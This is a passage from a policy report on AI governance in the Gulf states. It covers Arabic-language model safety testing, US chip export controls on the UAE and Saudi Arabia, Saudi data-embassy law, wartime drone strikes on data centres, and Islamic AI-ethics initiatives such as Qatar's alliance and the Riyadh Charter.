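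The Jais team fixed the problem by rewording one of the judge's questions. The change may well have been justified, but a developer that adjusts the scoring for its own model is doing what Al Bannai warned against. Abed and colleagues, who had no stake in Jais, give the team's criticism some support, since they also found that automated judges such as GPT-4o did poorly compared with people. Their results rely on human raters, so that criticism does not refute them. English safety training probably carries over to Arabic in part, but the size of the shortfall is uncertain.

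G42's framework says only that the company "may" test Arabic or Hindi models in those languages. English tests might be enough for the capability thresholds, since a model that can explain how to grow a pathogen in English is dangerous whatever it does in Arabic. But testers have to check safeguards in every language the model can use, including dialects, because an attacker needs only one in which the model fails to refuse.

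Gulf developers also have better material for Arabic safety tests than they did when Kamal Abdel-Malek called for such tests in Emarat Al Youm. *SalamahBench* (2026), an evaluation by dialect and type of harm, describes AraSafe, a collection of 12,141 prompts that people typed into a website. Two people labelled each prompt, and a curated subset of 1,254 is harmful. The rest could supply the harmless requests that such tests also need.

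### Who could do the testing

In May 2026, the UAE's Cyber Security Council set up a National AI Test and Validation Lab with the American company Cisco and the software firm Open Innovation AI. WAM's *UAE Cyber Security Council, Cisco, Open Innovation AI establish national AI test* (2026) reports that the lab will check models and agents for security problems such as data leaks, hidden instructions that hijack an agent, and tampering with model files. Systems that pass will get a national certification mark.

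In their announcement, published by Zawya as *UAE Cyber Security Council, Cisco and Open Innovation AI establish national AI*, the lab's founders promise "sovereign, independent assessment". The lab is organisationally independent of G42 and TII, but all three answer to the same leadership, so failing a G42 model would be awkward. The lab could earn trust by publishing the names of products that fail its tests as well as those it certifies.

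Open Innovation AI's chief executive expects the lab to analyse tens to hundreds of thousands of agents a year. Analysing 100,000 a year would mean completing one about every five minutes around the clock, which only automated tests can manage. Such tests are suited to finding common security flaws, but specialists need weeks to find out whether a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon. The announcement does not mention biological risks.

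Universities with the Arabic expertise to assess models often build them too, which creates a conflict of interest. The Mohamed bin Zayed University helps develop Jais, and Hamad Bin Khalifa University in Doha developed Fanar. In Saudi Arabia, SDAIA has the same conflict because it develops ALLaM.

Gulf institutions could test one another's models. Researchers in Doha could examine Falcon and ALLaM, for example, and a team in Riyadh could examine Jais and Fanar. Rivals have a motive to look hard for faults. The GCC could also agree on a set of Arabic test prompts and keep part of it secret, so that developers could not train their models to pass. To test for biological and cyber dangers, the Gulf states would probably need help at first from a more experienced body, such as Britain's AI Security Institute.

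Gulf testers would still be unable to fully test the most capable models used in the region. They can send requests to a closed American model, but they need the developer's agreement to examine its weights or test it without its safeguards.

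## Chip exports and data centres: the conditions set by the United States

The strictest rules on AI in the Gulf come from the United States. A Saudi hospital can ignore SDAIA's risk framework without paying a fine, and the UAE's AI charter contains no penalties. But a company in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh that wants thousands of Nvidia's best chips has to satisfy the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control agency. BIS rules still apply after the chips leave the United States, so they cover resale and, since November 2026, renting computing time to certain customers. A wilful violation can lead to 20 years in prison, and BIS can also cut a foreign company off from American technology.

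### From announcements to chips

Donald Trump visited the Gulf in May 2025 and announced AI agreements with Saudi Arabia and the UAE. The Emirati plan centred on a campus of data centres in Abu Dhabi with a capacity of 5 gigawatts, nearly as much as the country's Barakah nuclear power station can generate. G42 leads the project. Nvidia agreed to ship 18,000 chips to Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, which owns Humain. Computer Weekly reported that these were the first of "several hundred thousand" over five years, which together would draw half a gigawatt.

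The governments did not publish the full terms. Reuters reported at the time that a preliminary version would let the UAE import 500,000 advanced chips a year, with a fifth for G42 and the rest for American companies. No official text confirms that split. OpenAI planned to take about 20 per cent of the campus but had not signed a lease by September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026).

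Six months after Trump's visit, the US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allowed G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, called this a milestone in a "trusted and enduring partnership", as The National's *US approves export of Nvidia AI chips to UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2025) reports.

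The 35,000 chips were a small step towards the planned campus. If the "several hundred thousand" chips in the Saudi plan means 250,000, the plan implies about 2 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 35,000 chips would need about 70 megawatts, or 1.4 per cent of the campus's planned capacity, and filling the campus would take about 2.5 million chips.

In July 2026 BIS loosened its controls on the UAE much further. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) moved the country into a group of close export control partners and let selected buyers there import advanced chips without a licence. Saudi Arabia did not receive the same treatment.

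| Buyer | Does it need a US licence for advanced chips? |
|---|---|
| UAE government agencies | No |
| G42 and its cloud company, Core42 | No, until 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, for use in the UAE | No, with no end date |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi AI investment company | Yes, but BIS intends to look favourably on applications |
| Other companies in the UAE, including state-owned ones | Yes, unless BIS adds them to its list |
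| Humain | Yes |

The rule favours American firms without reserving a percentage of chips for them: eight American companies have open-ended access, while G42's access lapses after nine months. To keep access, G42 and Core42 must either become American companies or apply again to BIS.

Nobody outside the two governments seems to know what G42 would have to do to become an American company. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) reports that US export control experts had never seen such a clause. G42 might only have to incorporate in an American state, or it might have to sell a majority stake. It could also put its most sensitive operations under a separate American board. The company said only that it was weighing its prospects and would comply with the rules. Emirati officials have indicated that G42 plans to become mostly American-owned, according to people quoted in Hindustan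 Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*.

That Wall Street Journal article attributes the upgrade largely to the war. The UAE had carried out dozens of airstrikes on Iran and intercepted hundreds of missiles, and the rule cites the country's "key role" in the American operation. The article also reports that four days before Trump's second inauguration, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, who controls G42 and is the UAE's national security adviser, and other investors agreed to pay $500 million for 49 per cent of the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. Democrats call this a major conflict of interest, and the White House denies that there is any conflict. Because the UAE's access depends so much on the alliance and the current administration, it could end if either does, even if G42 guards its chips carefully.

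Humain still has to apply for licences. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS restored licence requirements in November for several groups of countries, one of which includes Saudi Arabia. The Saudi Ministry of Communications and Information Technology puts the kingdom's data centre capacity at more than 440 megawatts, up from under 80. In Arab News' *Kingdom seeks to attract AI companies with computing capacity, capital, market access* (2026), a Saudi minister described plans for more than 14 gigawatts, about 32 times the present capacity. American officials could delay the chips for any part of these plans.

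### Who may use the machines

The Commerce Department said that G42 and Humain had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements" in return for the 2025 approvals, but it did not list them, so outsiders cannot check whether they are rigorous. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) urged Washington to publish the requirements as part of a clear roadmap for exports to the Gulf.

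In February 2026, G42 announced plans to build an "assurance framework" for its American chips. Jacob Helberg, a senior US State Department official, told a congressional committee that the company would use cryptographic tracking and verify who its end users were. *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* (Combs, 2026) quotes him as saying that American policymakers could have "total transparency" about improper access to G42's clusters. Such tracking usually works by giving each chip a secret key that it uses to sign messages. If a chip stops responding, or responds from the wrong place, its owner has to explain why. This can detect a stolen chip, but a legitimate customer could still rent an untouched chip and pass the results to someone else.

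The limits on Chinese equipment are also mostly private. G42 said in 2023 that it would phase out Chinese hardware, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in April 2024. Asia Today's *전쟁 목표물로 떠오르는 AI 데이터센터…중동 5곳 피격*, a Korean report, says that all six GCC states promised AI investments with the United States on condition that they move away from Chinese AI technology. But neither the 2025 statement nor the July rule lists equipment that a Gulf data centre must remove, so an operator cannot tell from either text whether a Chinese network switch would endanger a chip licence.

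The rules on Chinese customers are public and much more exact. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, requires a licence when a data centre anywhere provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Before then, a Chinese company that could not import the best chips might rent them abroad.

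BIS measures computing power in "total processing performance", or TPP, which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, does about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, for a TPP of about 15,800. BIS set the threshold at 12 million, or roughly 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate of 750. A few hundred of the much faster GB300s, about 1 per cent of G42's allowance from 2025, would cross the threshold.

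Suppose a start-up in Singapore asks a data centre in Abu Dhabi for 1,000 H100s.

1. The data centre checks who owns and controls the start-up, and finds a parent company in Shanghai.
2. It adds up the computing power. A thousand H100s come to about 15.8 million TPP, which is over the threshold.
3. It cannot avoid the rule by putting 500 chips at each of two linked sites, because BIS counts sites that share their work as one.
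4. It applies for a licence, which BIS considers case by case. If the start-up only wants to recommend products to shoppers, the data centre can file a report instead.
5. If the start-up turns out to be independent but is training a model for a client in Shanghai, the data centre still needs a licence.

Suppliers have to check as well. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that if a data centre cannot or will not describe its customer checks, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a forbidden use. The exporter could then break the law by shipping more chips. The rule also covers chips already in place. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that a data centre needs authorisation if it later starts serving such customers. One already serving them when the rule took effect has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

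G42's licence-free status does not exempt it from the new control. Under the July rule, approved companies remain subject to BIS's separate restrictions on end uses, and BIS included the new control in those restrictions. An Emirati company operating in the UAE therefore needs American permission to take on a large Chinese customer, even if the UAE government has no objection.

### Chip security and model safety

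The published conditions cover where chips are, who owns them and who uses them. None requires anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities. The private conditions of 2025 may go further, but the Commerce Department described them only as security and reporting requirements.

BIS justifies the November rule partly by the danger that AI models could be used for purposes such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and disinformation. But the rule applies according to the customer's nationality, so it misses many dangerous models and covers some harmless ones. A Chinese company that wanted 1,000 H100s in Abu Dhabi to forecast sandstorms would need a licence. An American company could use 100,000 to train a model that helped novices make biological weapons, and these export conditions would not require a test or a report.

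The same rule also removed an American control on models themselves. In January 2025 the Biden administration had introduced a licence requirement for exporting the weights (the trained model files) of the most advanced closed models. The United States never enforced it, and Holland & Knight list it among the provisions that BIS has abolished. The requirement was meant to keep models from people who might misuse them, and would not have improved how the models behaved.

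Chip security can still help with safety indirectly. A dangerous model is harder to steal from a data centre with guards, access logs and verified customers. G42's tracking system could become a prototype for the international register of chips that inspectors would need to enforce an AI treaty. At present, though, the system is meant to reassure one government, and the UAE's neighbours would learn nothing from it about what anyone trains in Abu Dhabi.

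### Saudi Arabia's data embassies

Saudi Arabia has looked to data embassies as another way to reassure foreign suppliers and customers. A data embassy is a data centre in one country under the legal control of another. According to Reed Smith, Estonia and Luxembourg agreed on the first in 2017. Estonia wanted a copy of its essential records that would survive an attack on its territory, and Luxembourg gave the servers protection similar to an embassy's.

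In April 2025, the Saudi communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law that would extend the idea to companies. Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law* describes three types of hub.

- A private hub would host a foreign government's own data and services. Its staff and premises would have immunities under a treaty with Saudi Arabia.
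- An extended hub would let a foreign operator run services under foreign law. This would also need a treaty, and the foreign government would have to guarantee that the operator complied.
- A virtual hub would belong to an ordinary service provider, which could place a customer's content under the law of the customer's own country.

If a French insurer stored its claims in a virtual hub in Riyadh, a dispute over the data would go to a French court. The Saudi authorities could still act if they reasonably thought that hosting the content might harm the kingdom or another state. To protect national security, the Council of Ministers could also end any arrangement. A virtual hub's customers would then have at least 120 days to leave, while for the other two types of hub the treaty would set the period (Al Tamimi & Company, 2025).

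That may be less time than it seems. A large company could plausibly have a 100-petabyte archive, and moving it over a dedicated 100-gigabit-per-second line would take about 93 days, running without interruption.

In May 2025 some commentators saw the Saudi draft law mainly as a way to get chips. According to EnterpriseAM, Bloomberg suggested that data embassies could let the United States keep control of computing power in the kingdom and prevent Chinese access. But access to chips depended less on the law than this suggested. Nvidia announced its Saudi deal while the draft was still open for comment, and the Commerce Department approved Humain's chips without the law. Even under the draft, American export rules would still cover the chips that processed the insurer's files, although French law would cover the files themselves.

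Saudi Arabia had not enacted the draft by May 2026, according to CMS, and does not appear to have done so by December.

### Attacks on data centres during the war

Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE in the first days of the war, and a strike near a third, in Bahrain, damaged it. Amazon first said that "objects" had caused sparks and a fire at one of the Emirati sites. On 2 March it used its service dashboard to confirm the drone strikes, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports damage to a second Bahraini site in April.

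The evidence for other attacks comes from press reports. Asia Today cites an August CNN count of at least five data centres that Iran and the United States had attacked. The count includes an Iranian missile strike on an Amazon site in Bahrain on 21 July. Iran said it had hit the site because Amazon provided cloud services for American military intelligence. Mediafax's *Nu doar rafinăriile sunt bombardate*, a Romanian report on the same CNN story, says the United States struck a data centre in Iran.

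In September Amazon said it could not restore its damaged Bahrain facility or one of its UAE zones, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026). In Bahrain, it had exhausted every option for recovering data that customers had not already moved. The Okaz columnist advised institutions to prepare to work without their AI systems for a month, which now looks short.

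EnterpriseAM found that work on more than $100 billion of large AI projects in the Gulf had continued without broad stoppages, although insurance had become much more expensive. Mediafax reports that some insurers refuse to cover data centres in high-risk areas. Egypt sees an opportunity, and two Egyptian companies have committed $400 million to compete for data centre business.

The UAE is considering spreading the 5-gigawatt campus across the country. If it built ten 500-megawatt sites, a strike that destroyed one would take out a tenth of the capacity, but the air force would have to defend all ten. Developers and officials have also discussed underground sites and defences against drones. Iran has threatened Gulf companies as well as American ones. Its Revolutionary Guards named G42 among 18 possible targets in March. Gulf states offer money, land and energy in exchange for chips, and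 in October the speaker of Iran's parliament warned the region's governments and funds not to give any of these to AI companies that aided attacks on Iran.

### What a host can ask for

Hosting compute could in principle give Gulf states some influence over AI safety. The Middle East Institute argues that the United States must expand its computing capacity abroad to stay ahead of China, and that the Gulf has become the main place to do it. A host controls the land, electricity and building permits, so it could use the lease to require a developer to share safety test results before running a new model on the site, report serious incidents within a day, or let local experts test the model in Arabic. Hosting would be a firmer basis for influence than investment, which Sengupta hopes will give the Gulf a say, because a host can withhold electricity, while a shareholder can only vote or sell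 its shares.

A developer can get around such demands by training its most dangerous model in Texas and using Abu Dhabi only to answer customers' questions. The host then learns of the model after the riskiest stage is over. If the UAE asks for too much, the developer can also negotiate with Saudi Arabia or Egypt instead. The GCC states could prevent this by agreeing on the same safety terms for every lease, so that none of them has to be the first to ask.

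The UAE has less leverage than the United States. Suppose a developer has 10 gigawatts of capacity worldwide, 1 of them in Abu Dhabi. If the UAE shuts it out, the developer loses a tenth of its capacity and can rebuild elsewhere. If the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stops approving chips for G42, the company keeps the chips it has but cannot replace them as they wear out. If chips last five years and G42's are evenly spread in age, it would lose a fifth of them every year, and the rest would fall behind newer chips. The supplier also keeps the chip designs, and the developer keeps the weights of its closed models even when they run in the UAE.

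Critics therefore see the deals as a deeper form of dependence. EnterpriseAM writes that if G42 gave up its Emirati identity, this would be a significant blow to the idea that a Gulf company can be a major force in frontier AI. The change would also put the safety framework that G42 wrote in Abu Dhabi under American owners, who could keep, improve or drop it. Wherever it was located, a data centre running only closed American models would fail Al Bannai's test of sovereign AI.

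Even if they had refused the deals, the UAE and Saudi Arabia would still have been dependent on other countries, because they cannot make advanced chips themselves. Chinese chips are slower, and fewer are available. With the deals, the two countries at least gain engineers who know how to run very large data centres, and spare capacity on which their own researchers could test models.

The UAE has used its bargaining power to get more chips. After the war began, its officials went directly to the White House to ask for a better export status, and within months they had it. Neither the rule that followed nor the published accounts of the talks mention any Emirati request about the safety of the models that will run on those chips.

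## Qatar's Global Alliance for AI Ethics and Islamic ethics

On 7 July 2026, Qatar's communications minister, Mohammed bin Ali Al Mannai, announced a Global Alliance for AI Ethics at the first UN dialogue on AI governance, in Geneva. The alliance wants "diverse ethical values and cultural traditions" to shape international technical standards and rules, according to Gulf Times' *Qatar announces launch of the Global Alliance for AI Ethics* (2026). Qatar was seeking a different kind of influence from the UAE, which won its exemption from American chip licences the same month.

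Hamad Bin Khalifa University hosts the alliance, and the university's Research Center for Islamic Legislation and Ethics (CILE) did much of the preparation. The centre's head, Mohammed Ghaly, is co-chair of the alliance. He studied at Al-Azhar in Cairo and at Leiden, and specialises in Islam and biomedical ethics, according to *Mohammed Ghaly*, a profile on the centre's website.

Hamad Bin Khalifa University held a conference on AI and moral traditions in Doha on 28 and 29 September 2025. *AI Ethics conference held in Qatar by Hamad Bin Khalifa University* (Skoltech, 2025) lists UNESCO, two Qatari ministries and the Moscow technology institute Skoltech among the partners. Speakers discussed health care, urban design, security, education, finance and work. They also debated software that advises military commanders and how the laws of war apply to it. Hamad Bin Khalifa University (2025) reported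 that the conference recommended moving beyond a "mainly Western-dominated conversation".

### An observatory and an archive

The alliance's advisory board met for the first time in Geneva. The launch announcement, Qatar News Agency's *HBKU*, described two projects but did not name the board's members. The first project, a Global AI Ethics Observatory, would audit AI systems, give them ethical scores and compare them. It would focus particularly on cultural bias, according to Al Jazeera's *حوكمة الذكاء الاصطناعي.. لماذا يجب أن يكون للعالم العربي صوت؟* ("AI governance: why must the Arab world have a voice?", July 2026), an essay whose writer refers to the alliance as "we".

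An auditor could ask a chatbot, in English and in Arabic, whether a working daughter should move her widowed mother into a care home. If the answers always start with the daughter's career and never mention a duty to parents, raters from several countries would probably notice, and the auditor could report the pattern to the developer.

A single ethical score would be harder to justify. Suppose raters give chatbot A 9 out of 10 for respecting family duties and 4 for respecting personal choice, while chatbot B gets 6 and 8. With equal weights, B wins by 7 to 6.5. If family duties count double, A wins by 7.3 to 6.7. Because the ranking depends on the weights the observatory chooses, separate ratings would be more useful to a ministry than totals alone. The university would also be scoring the competitors of its own model, Fanar.

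The second project, Global Heritage AI, would digitise neglected archives on a large scale and use them to improve language models, especially in Arabic. This usually involves photographing each page, converting the image to text with software and correcting the result by hand. Correction matters in Arabic because many letters differ only by their dots. A stray dot turns *ḥabl* (rope) into *jabal* (mountain), and even at 99 per cent accuracy, a page of 1,500 letters would contain about 15 errors.

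The essayist wants the project to secure both better models and sovereignty over the data, but these aims conflict. If the university publishes the texts, any company in California can train on them for free, but if it withholds them, the models that most Arabs use won't be trained on them. The university could compromise by licensing the archive to developers who agree to share the results of their safety tests in Arabic.

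### Western ethics as a neutral export

The essayist begins the case for the alliance by arguing that debates in applied ethics usually start in the West, where most of the research takes place, and that Western scholars answer them from secular values. These scholars then export their answers as a "neutral" international discourse. The essayist says medical ethics grew up within religious traditions and lost its religious dimension this way. In environmental ethics, some writers went further and blamed religion for the environmental crisis.

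The essayist argues that Muslim societies have responded in two inadequate ways. Some accept the Western product and give it an Islamic label by adding general verses from the Quran or sayings of the Prophet. Others reject it to protect their identity. Either way, the rest of the world treats their views as a local exception to a universal rule. The essayist thinks the greatest loss was that Muslim scholars were absent while the discourse was taking shape, and does not want them to miss that stage with AI.

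A 2019 review supports the complaint about authorship. Anna Jobin and two colleagues in Zurich examined 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines and found that about 40 per cent came from the United States and Britain. African and South American countries were represented only through international bodies.

The history is less one-sided than the essayist suggests. Lynn White, the American historian whose 1967 article did the most to blame Christianity for environmental damage, also proposed Saint Francis of Assisi as a patron saint for ecologists. A principle drafted in Brussels can still be right for Qatar. If a bank refuses a nurse a loan on the basis of its model, she needs an explanation, whoever first proposed requiring one. A principle's Western origin is a better reason to look for questions it leaves out than to distrust what it says.

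### What public reason asks of believers

The essayist traces the exclusion of religion to the American philosopher John Rawls and his idea of public reason. Citizens of a democracy disagree about God and the good life, yet the same laws coerce all of them. Rawls therefore thought that, on the most basic political questions, they owe one another reasons that people of other beliefs could accept. Suppose a legislator wants to stop an AI lending app from charging interest. Citing the Quran's ban on usury would not be enough, because the ban gives a Hindu borrower no reason to agree. Evidence that the app traps poor families in debt would be a public reason.

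According to the essayist, this method requires religious premises to be completely neutralised. Rawls's later view was milder. In a 1997 essay, he allowed citizens to bring religious arguments into political debate at any time, as long as they eventually offered public reasons for the same conclusion. He also cited Abdullahi An-Na'im, a Sudanese scholar of Islamic law, as an example of how a Muslim could support constitutional democracy on Islamic grounds. His limits on religious argument never applied to university conferences or sermons.

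The alliance would redefine public reason to include religious and traditional ethics, with each tradition putting its views in rational language that others can discuss. If this only means that Muslim scholars should join the debate and explain themselves to outsiders, Rawls had already accepted it. The alliance would depart from Rawls if it held that a religious reason could, by itself, justify a rule for people outside the religion. The essayist does not say which the alliance intends.

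The bolder version has some merit. The belief that personal choice outranks family duty is as open to dispute as many religious beliefs, but a secular ethicist can use it without translating it first. The secular German philosopher Jürgen Habermas accepted that believers should not have to do all the translating. The difficulty is coercion, because the Hindu borrower can challenge a statistic about debt but has no way to challenge a revelation, and will still have to obey the law.

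### Conflicts between and within traditions

Suppose a student in Doha tells her university's counselling chatbot that she is thinking of leaving Islam, and asks it not to inform her parents. The chatbot's developer has to choose one response to build in. A secular counsellor would keep her confidence. A conservative Muslim scholar might put protecting her faith first and involve the family. Another scholar might cite the Quran's statement that there is no compulsion in religion, and agree with the counsellor.

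An alliance of many traditions could choose to accept only the rules they all agree on. If five traditions each independently accepted 80 per cent of proposed rules, all five would accept only about 33 per cent, and those rules would surely not cover the student's case. Voting would produce more rules but let large traditions overrule small ones. Leaving the choice to each country would not work well in Qatar, where most residents are foreigners and many are Hindu or Christian. The chatbot could also let each user choose. Many people would find this fair, but it assumes that the individual should decide, and the traditions disagree about that.

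Mohammed Saeed Al Saqtri, a technology expert quoted in Qatar News Agency's *GAAIE*, hopes for common standards like those in civil aviation. The comparison suits only part of the problem. Every culture wants to prevent plane crashes and to stop chatbots from helping novices make biological weapons, so common tests for that kind of danger should be possible. The student's question involves no comparable failure that every culture wants to prevent.

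Deciding who speaks for a tradition is just as awkward. The essayist says that the advisory board brings together experts from different continents and moral traditions, but a single seat for "Islam" could go to a Sunni or a Shia, a state mufti or a dissident, a man or a woman. Public reason exists partly to protect people like the student, who would find it risky to argue her side in public because Qatar's penal code allows up to seven years in prison for insulting Islam.

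The four main Sunni schools of Islamic law disagreed for centuries about marriage, trade and worship while recognising one another as legitimate, and jurists wrote books recording their differences. The alliance could follow this example by publishing dissenting opinions beside its scores.

### The aims of the law and the prevention of harm

Scholars who apply Islamic ethics to AI often start from the *maqasid*, the higher aims of Islamic law. Al-Ghazali, a Persian theologian who died in 1111, listed five things that the law exists to protect: religion, life, intellect, lineage and property. Jurists also rank measures by how urgently they serve these aims. Necessities, without which life breaks down, come first, followed by needs, which relieve hardship, and then refinements.

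Their other main tool is a saying attributed to the Prophet, that there should be neither harm nor the returning of harm. Jurists derived maxims from it, such as that preventing harm takes priority over gaining a benefit, and that a person who cannot avoid harm should choose the lesser one. The Ottoman civil code of the 1870s included many of these maxims. Jordan's Civil Code of 1976 still contains such maxims, so a judge there can apply them to a software company.

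The two tools might work together in a case like the following. A woman in Alexandria receives a phone message from her husband saying three times that he divorces her. She asks an Arabic chatbot trained on digitised law books whether she is still married.

Islamic jurists and modern laws differ on the effect of a husband declaring divorce three times at once. Most classical Sunni jurists treated the divorce as final, and the couple could remarry only after the wife had married someone else and that marriage had ended. Egyptian law since 1929 has counted the triple declaration as a single divorce, which the husband can usually revoke during a waiting period. Shia jurists require two witnesses for a divorce. A chatbot trained on medieval texts could therefore describe classical doctrine accurately to a woman asking about her divorce but give her the wrong answer under Egyptian law.

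A jurist would first ask which aims are at stake. The woman's marital status affects lineage, because it bears on who is a child's legal father, property, through maintenance and inheritance, and religion, since she may be afraid of living in sin. These are serious matters, whereas getting an answer at midnight is at most a need. If the chatbot wrongly tells her she is divorced, she may leave home and lose support. Because preventing harm comes before gaining a benefit, the chatbot should not rule on her marriage.

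The chatbot could also hurt her by staying silent, especially if she is ashamed to ask at a mosque or her husband is violent. It would do less harm by explaining that the jurists differ, telling her what Egyptian law provides, and referring her to a court or to Dar al-Ifta, the state body that issues religious opinions. If she mentions threats, it should first tell her how to get help.

A secular legal aid lawyer would design much the same chatbot. The Islamic reasoning makes a modest but real contribution by adding knowledge of where the jurists disagree and by treating her fear of sin as a genuine interest rather than a confusion to clear up. The essayist's criticism still partly applies, because the essayist lists appeals to the *maqasid* among the ways Muslims have justified ideas made elsewhere. Scholars would have a stronger case if they could point to AI decisions that the *maqasid*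 changed.

One candidate is how fast to build powerful AI. In its launch announcement, the alliance called for a shift from a "prohibition-focused" discourse to one that enables innovation. The Islamic legal maxim that preventing harm takes priority over gaining a benefit favors more caution. But jurists generally discount remote harms, so a Muslim supporter of rapid development could reply that a catastrophe is too unlikely to count. Coxon and Hinton would disagree, and the argument would then be about how likely a catastrophe is, as it is among secular experts.

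### The Riyadh Charter

Saudi Arabia had sponsored an Islamic alternative two years before Qatar's announcement. The Islamic World Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (ICESCO), a body of 53 states based in Rabat, launched the Riyadh Charter on AI with SDAIA in September 2024. All 53 members approved it in March 2025, according to Arab News' *Islamic nations back Riyadh Charter for AI* (2025).

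In its *Islamic World Artificial Intelligence Charter* (2024), a paper for a meeting of education ministers, ICESCO argues that existing charters claim to be universal while ignoring local cultures, stay too abstract because they try to cover every sector, and fail to separate public uses of AI from private ones. It wants a "local universal", meaning principles that grow out of the Islamic world but make sense to everyone. ICESCO also acknowledges that some member states' laws protect people poorly against AI, which is unusually frank for an intergovernmental body.

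The paper's most original idea is a principle of truth and authenticity, which ICESCO says should go beyond transparency and explainability. This might matter when, for example, a chatbot tells users that it is a machine and explains how it works, but still invents a saying of the Prophet. For more than a thousand years, Muslim scholars have checked such sayings by examining the chain of people who passed them on. A developer could borrow from this method by making a model name the collection each saying comes from and blocking any saying that isn't in a database of those collections.

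Most of the charter's other principles are familiar. ICESCO sorts them into ethical design, ethical conduct and ethical governance, and includes human dignity, fairness, human control of AI, and compensation for people it harms. Of the seven international texts that ICESCO lists as inspirations, only the Jeddah Declaration comes from an Islamic body. MEA Tech Watch's *SDAIA and ICESCO Move to Activate Riyadh Charter on AI* lists principles including fairness, privacy, safety, transparency and accountability. This list closely matches the 2023 ethics principles of SDAIA, which helped to finalise the charter. The abstract of a talk by Ghaly, in *Islamic Ethical Discourse on AI*, describes this pattern in the Gulf, where official documents discuss widely circulated principles such as fairness and explainability at length and also stress the region's religious and cultural context.

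The evidence of religious backing is weaker than the charter's sponsors suggest. The abstract of ICESCO and SDAIA's *Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World* (2026), a reprint in an American journal, says that Islamic scholars have widely endorsed it, and cites a May 2025 session in Doha of the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a council of jurists. But ICESCO (2025) reports that its own director-general, Salim AlMalik, presented the charter there. He was also the session's rapporteur and chaired the committee that drafted its decisions.

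ICESCO signed an agreement with SDAIA that December to put the charter into practice (ICESCO, 2025). According to Leaders MENA, SDAIA's spokesman has since said that a new index will turn the charter's principles into indicators of each country's readiness for AI and progress in adopting it. An index that rewards adoption could rank a country highly for using a lot of AI, even if the AI harmed the people it made decisions about.

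### Muslim support for the Rome Call

The Rome Call for AI Ethics shows how Muslims can endorse a text from another religion. The Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body, issued it in February 2020, with Microsoft and IBM among the first signatories. Its six principles are transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. Its ethical section opens by drawing on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, so people of any religion or none could sign it.

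Muslim and Jewish leaders joined the Rome Call for AI Ethics on 10 January 2023. The RenAIssance Foundation's *The Abrahamic Commitment to the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2023) names the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace as one of the event's three organisers, with the Vatican foundation itself and a commission of Israel's Chief Rabbinate. The forum's president, the Mauritanian scholar Sheikh Abdallah bin Bayyah, spoke by recorded video. He also chairs the UAE's council for religious rulings.

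| | Global Alliance for AI Ethics | Riyadh Charter | Rome Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | A Qatari university, 2026 | ICESCO and SDAIA, 2024 | A Vatican academy, 2020 |
| Who speaks for Muslims | Academics and other experts | 53 governments | A senior jurist and his forum |
| Role of religion | A source of arguments in public debate | A source of principles for everyone | A motive for supporting shared principles |
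| Means of influence | Audits, scores and archives | An index of countries | Pledges by companies and religious leaders |

The Rome Call is close to what Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same principles for different reasons. By the essayist's standard, it might count as passive acceptance, because the Muslim signatories endorsed a text that Catholics had written three years earlier. But it avoided the problem of the student in Doha by not addressing such questions, and a Mauritanian jurist and an Israeli rabbi both agreed to it.

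Participants at the event also demanded more than the six principles did. According to USCCB's *North Star*, they jointly declared that voluntary rules could not keep up with such fast and far-reaching technology, and called for international regulation to promote compliance with ethical principles. An Emirati forum co-hosted the event, and a year later the UAE published an AI charter with no penalties.

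### Declared ethics and state practice

Islamic ethics could restrain governments as well as companies. An interior ministry might defend facial recognition cameras as a way to protect life, one of the five aims. A jurist could reply that the Quran forbids believers to spy on one another, and that another maxim limits any exception to what is necessary. By that reasoning, the police could use the cameras only for a specific threat and a limited time, and would have to delete the footage. Few senior muftis in the Gulf can press this argument, because the state appoints them.

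The essayist writes at length about Western dominance but does not mention surveillance or censorship by Arab governments. Scholars in Doha do study these issues. *Futures of AI-Powered Human Rights Governance*, published in a journal of the Doha Institute, examines AI's long-term effects on public freedoms in the Arab region and warns of biased algorithms and weaker human accountability.

Qatar's treatment of Malcolm Bidali is hard to reconcile with the alliance's promise to amplify voices from the Global South. Bidali, a Kenyan security guard in Doha, blogged under a pseudonym about migrant workers' lives. The authorities detained him in May 2021, held him in solitary confinement for weeks, and later fined him 25,000 riyals (about $6,800) for spreading false news. To learn how AI affects people in Qatar, the alliance would need to hear from workers like him, who would need to be sure they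 could speak safely.

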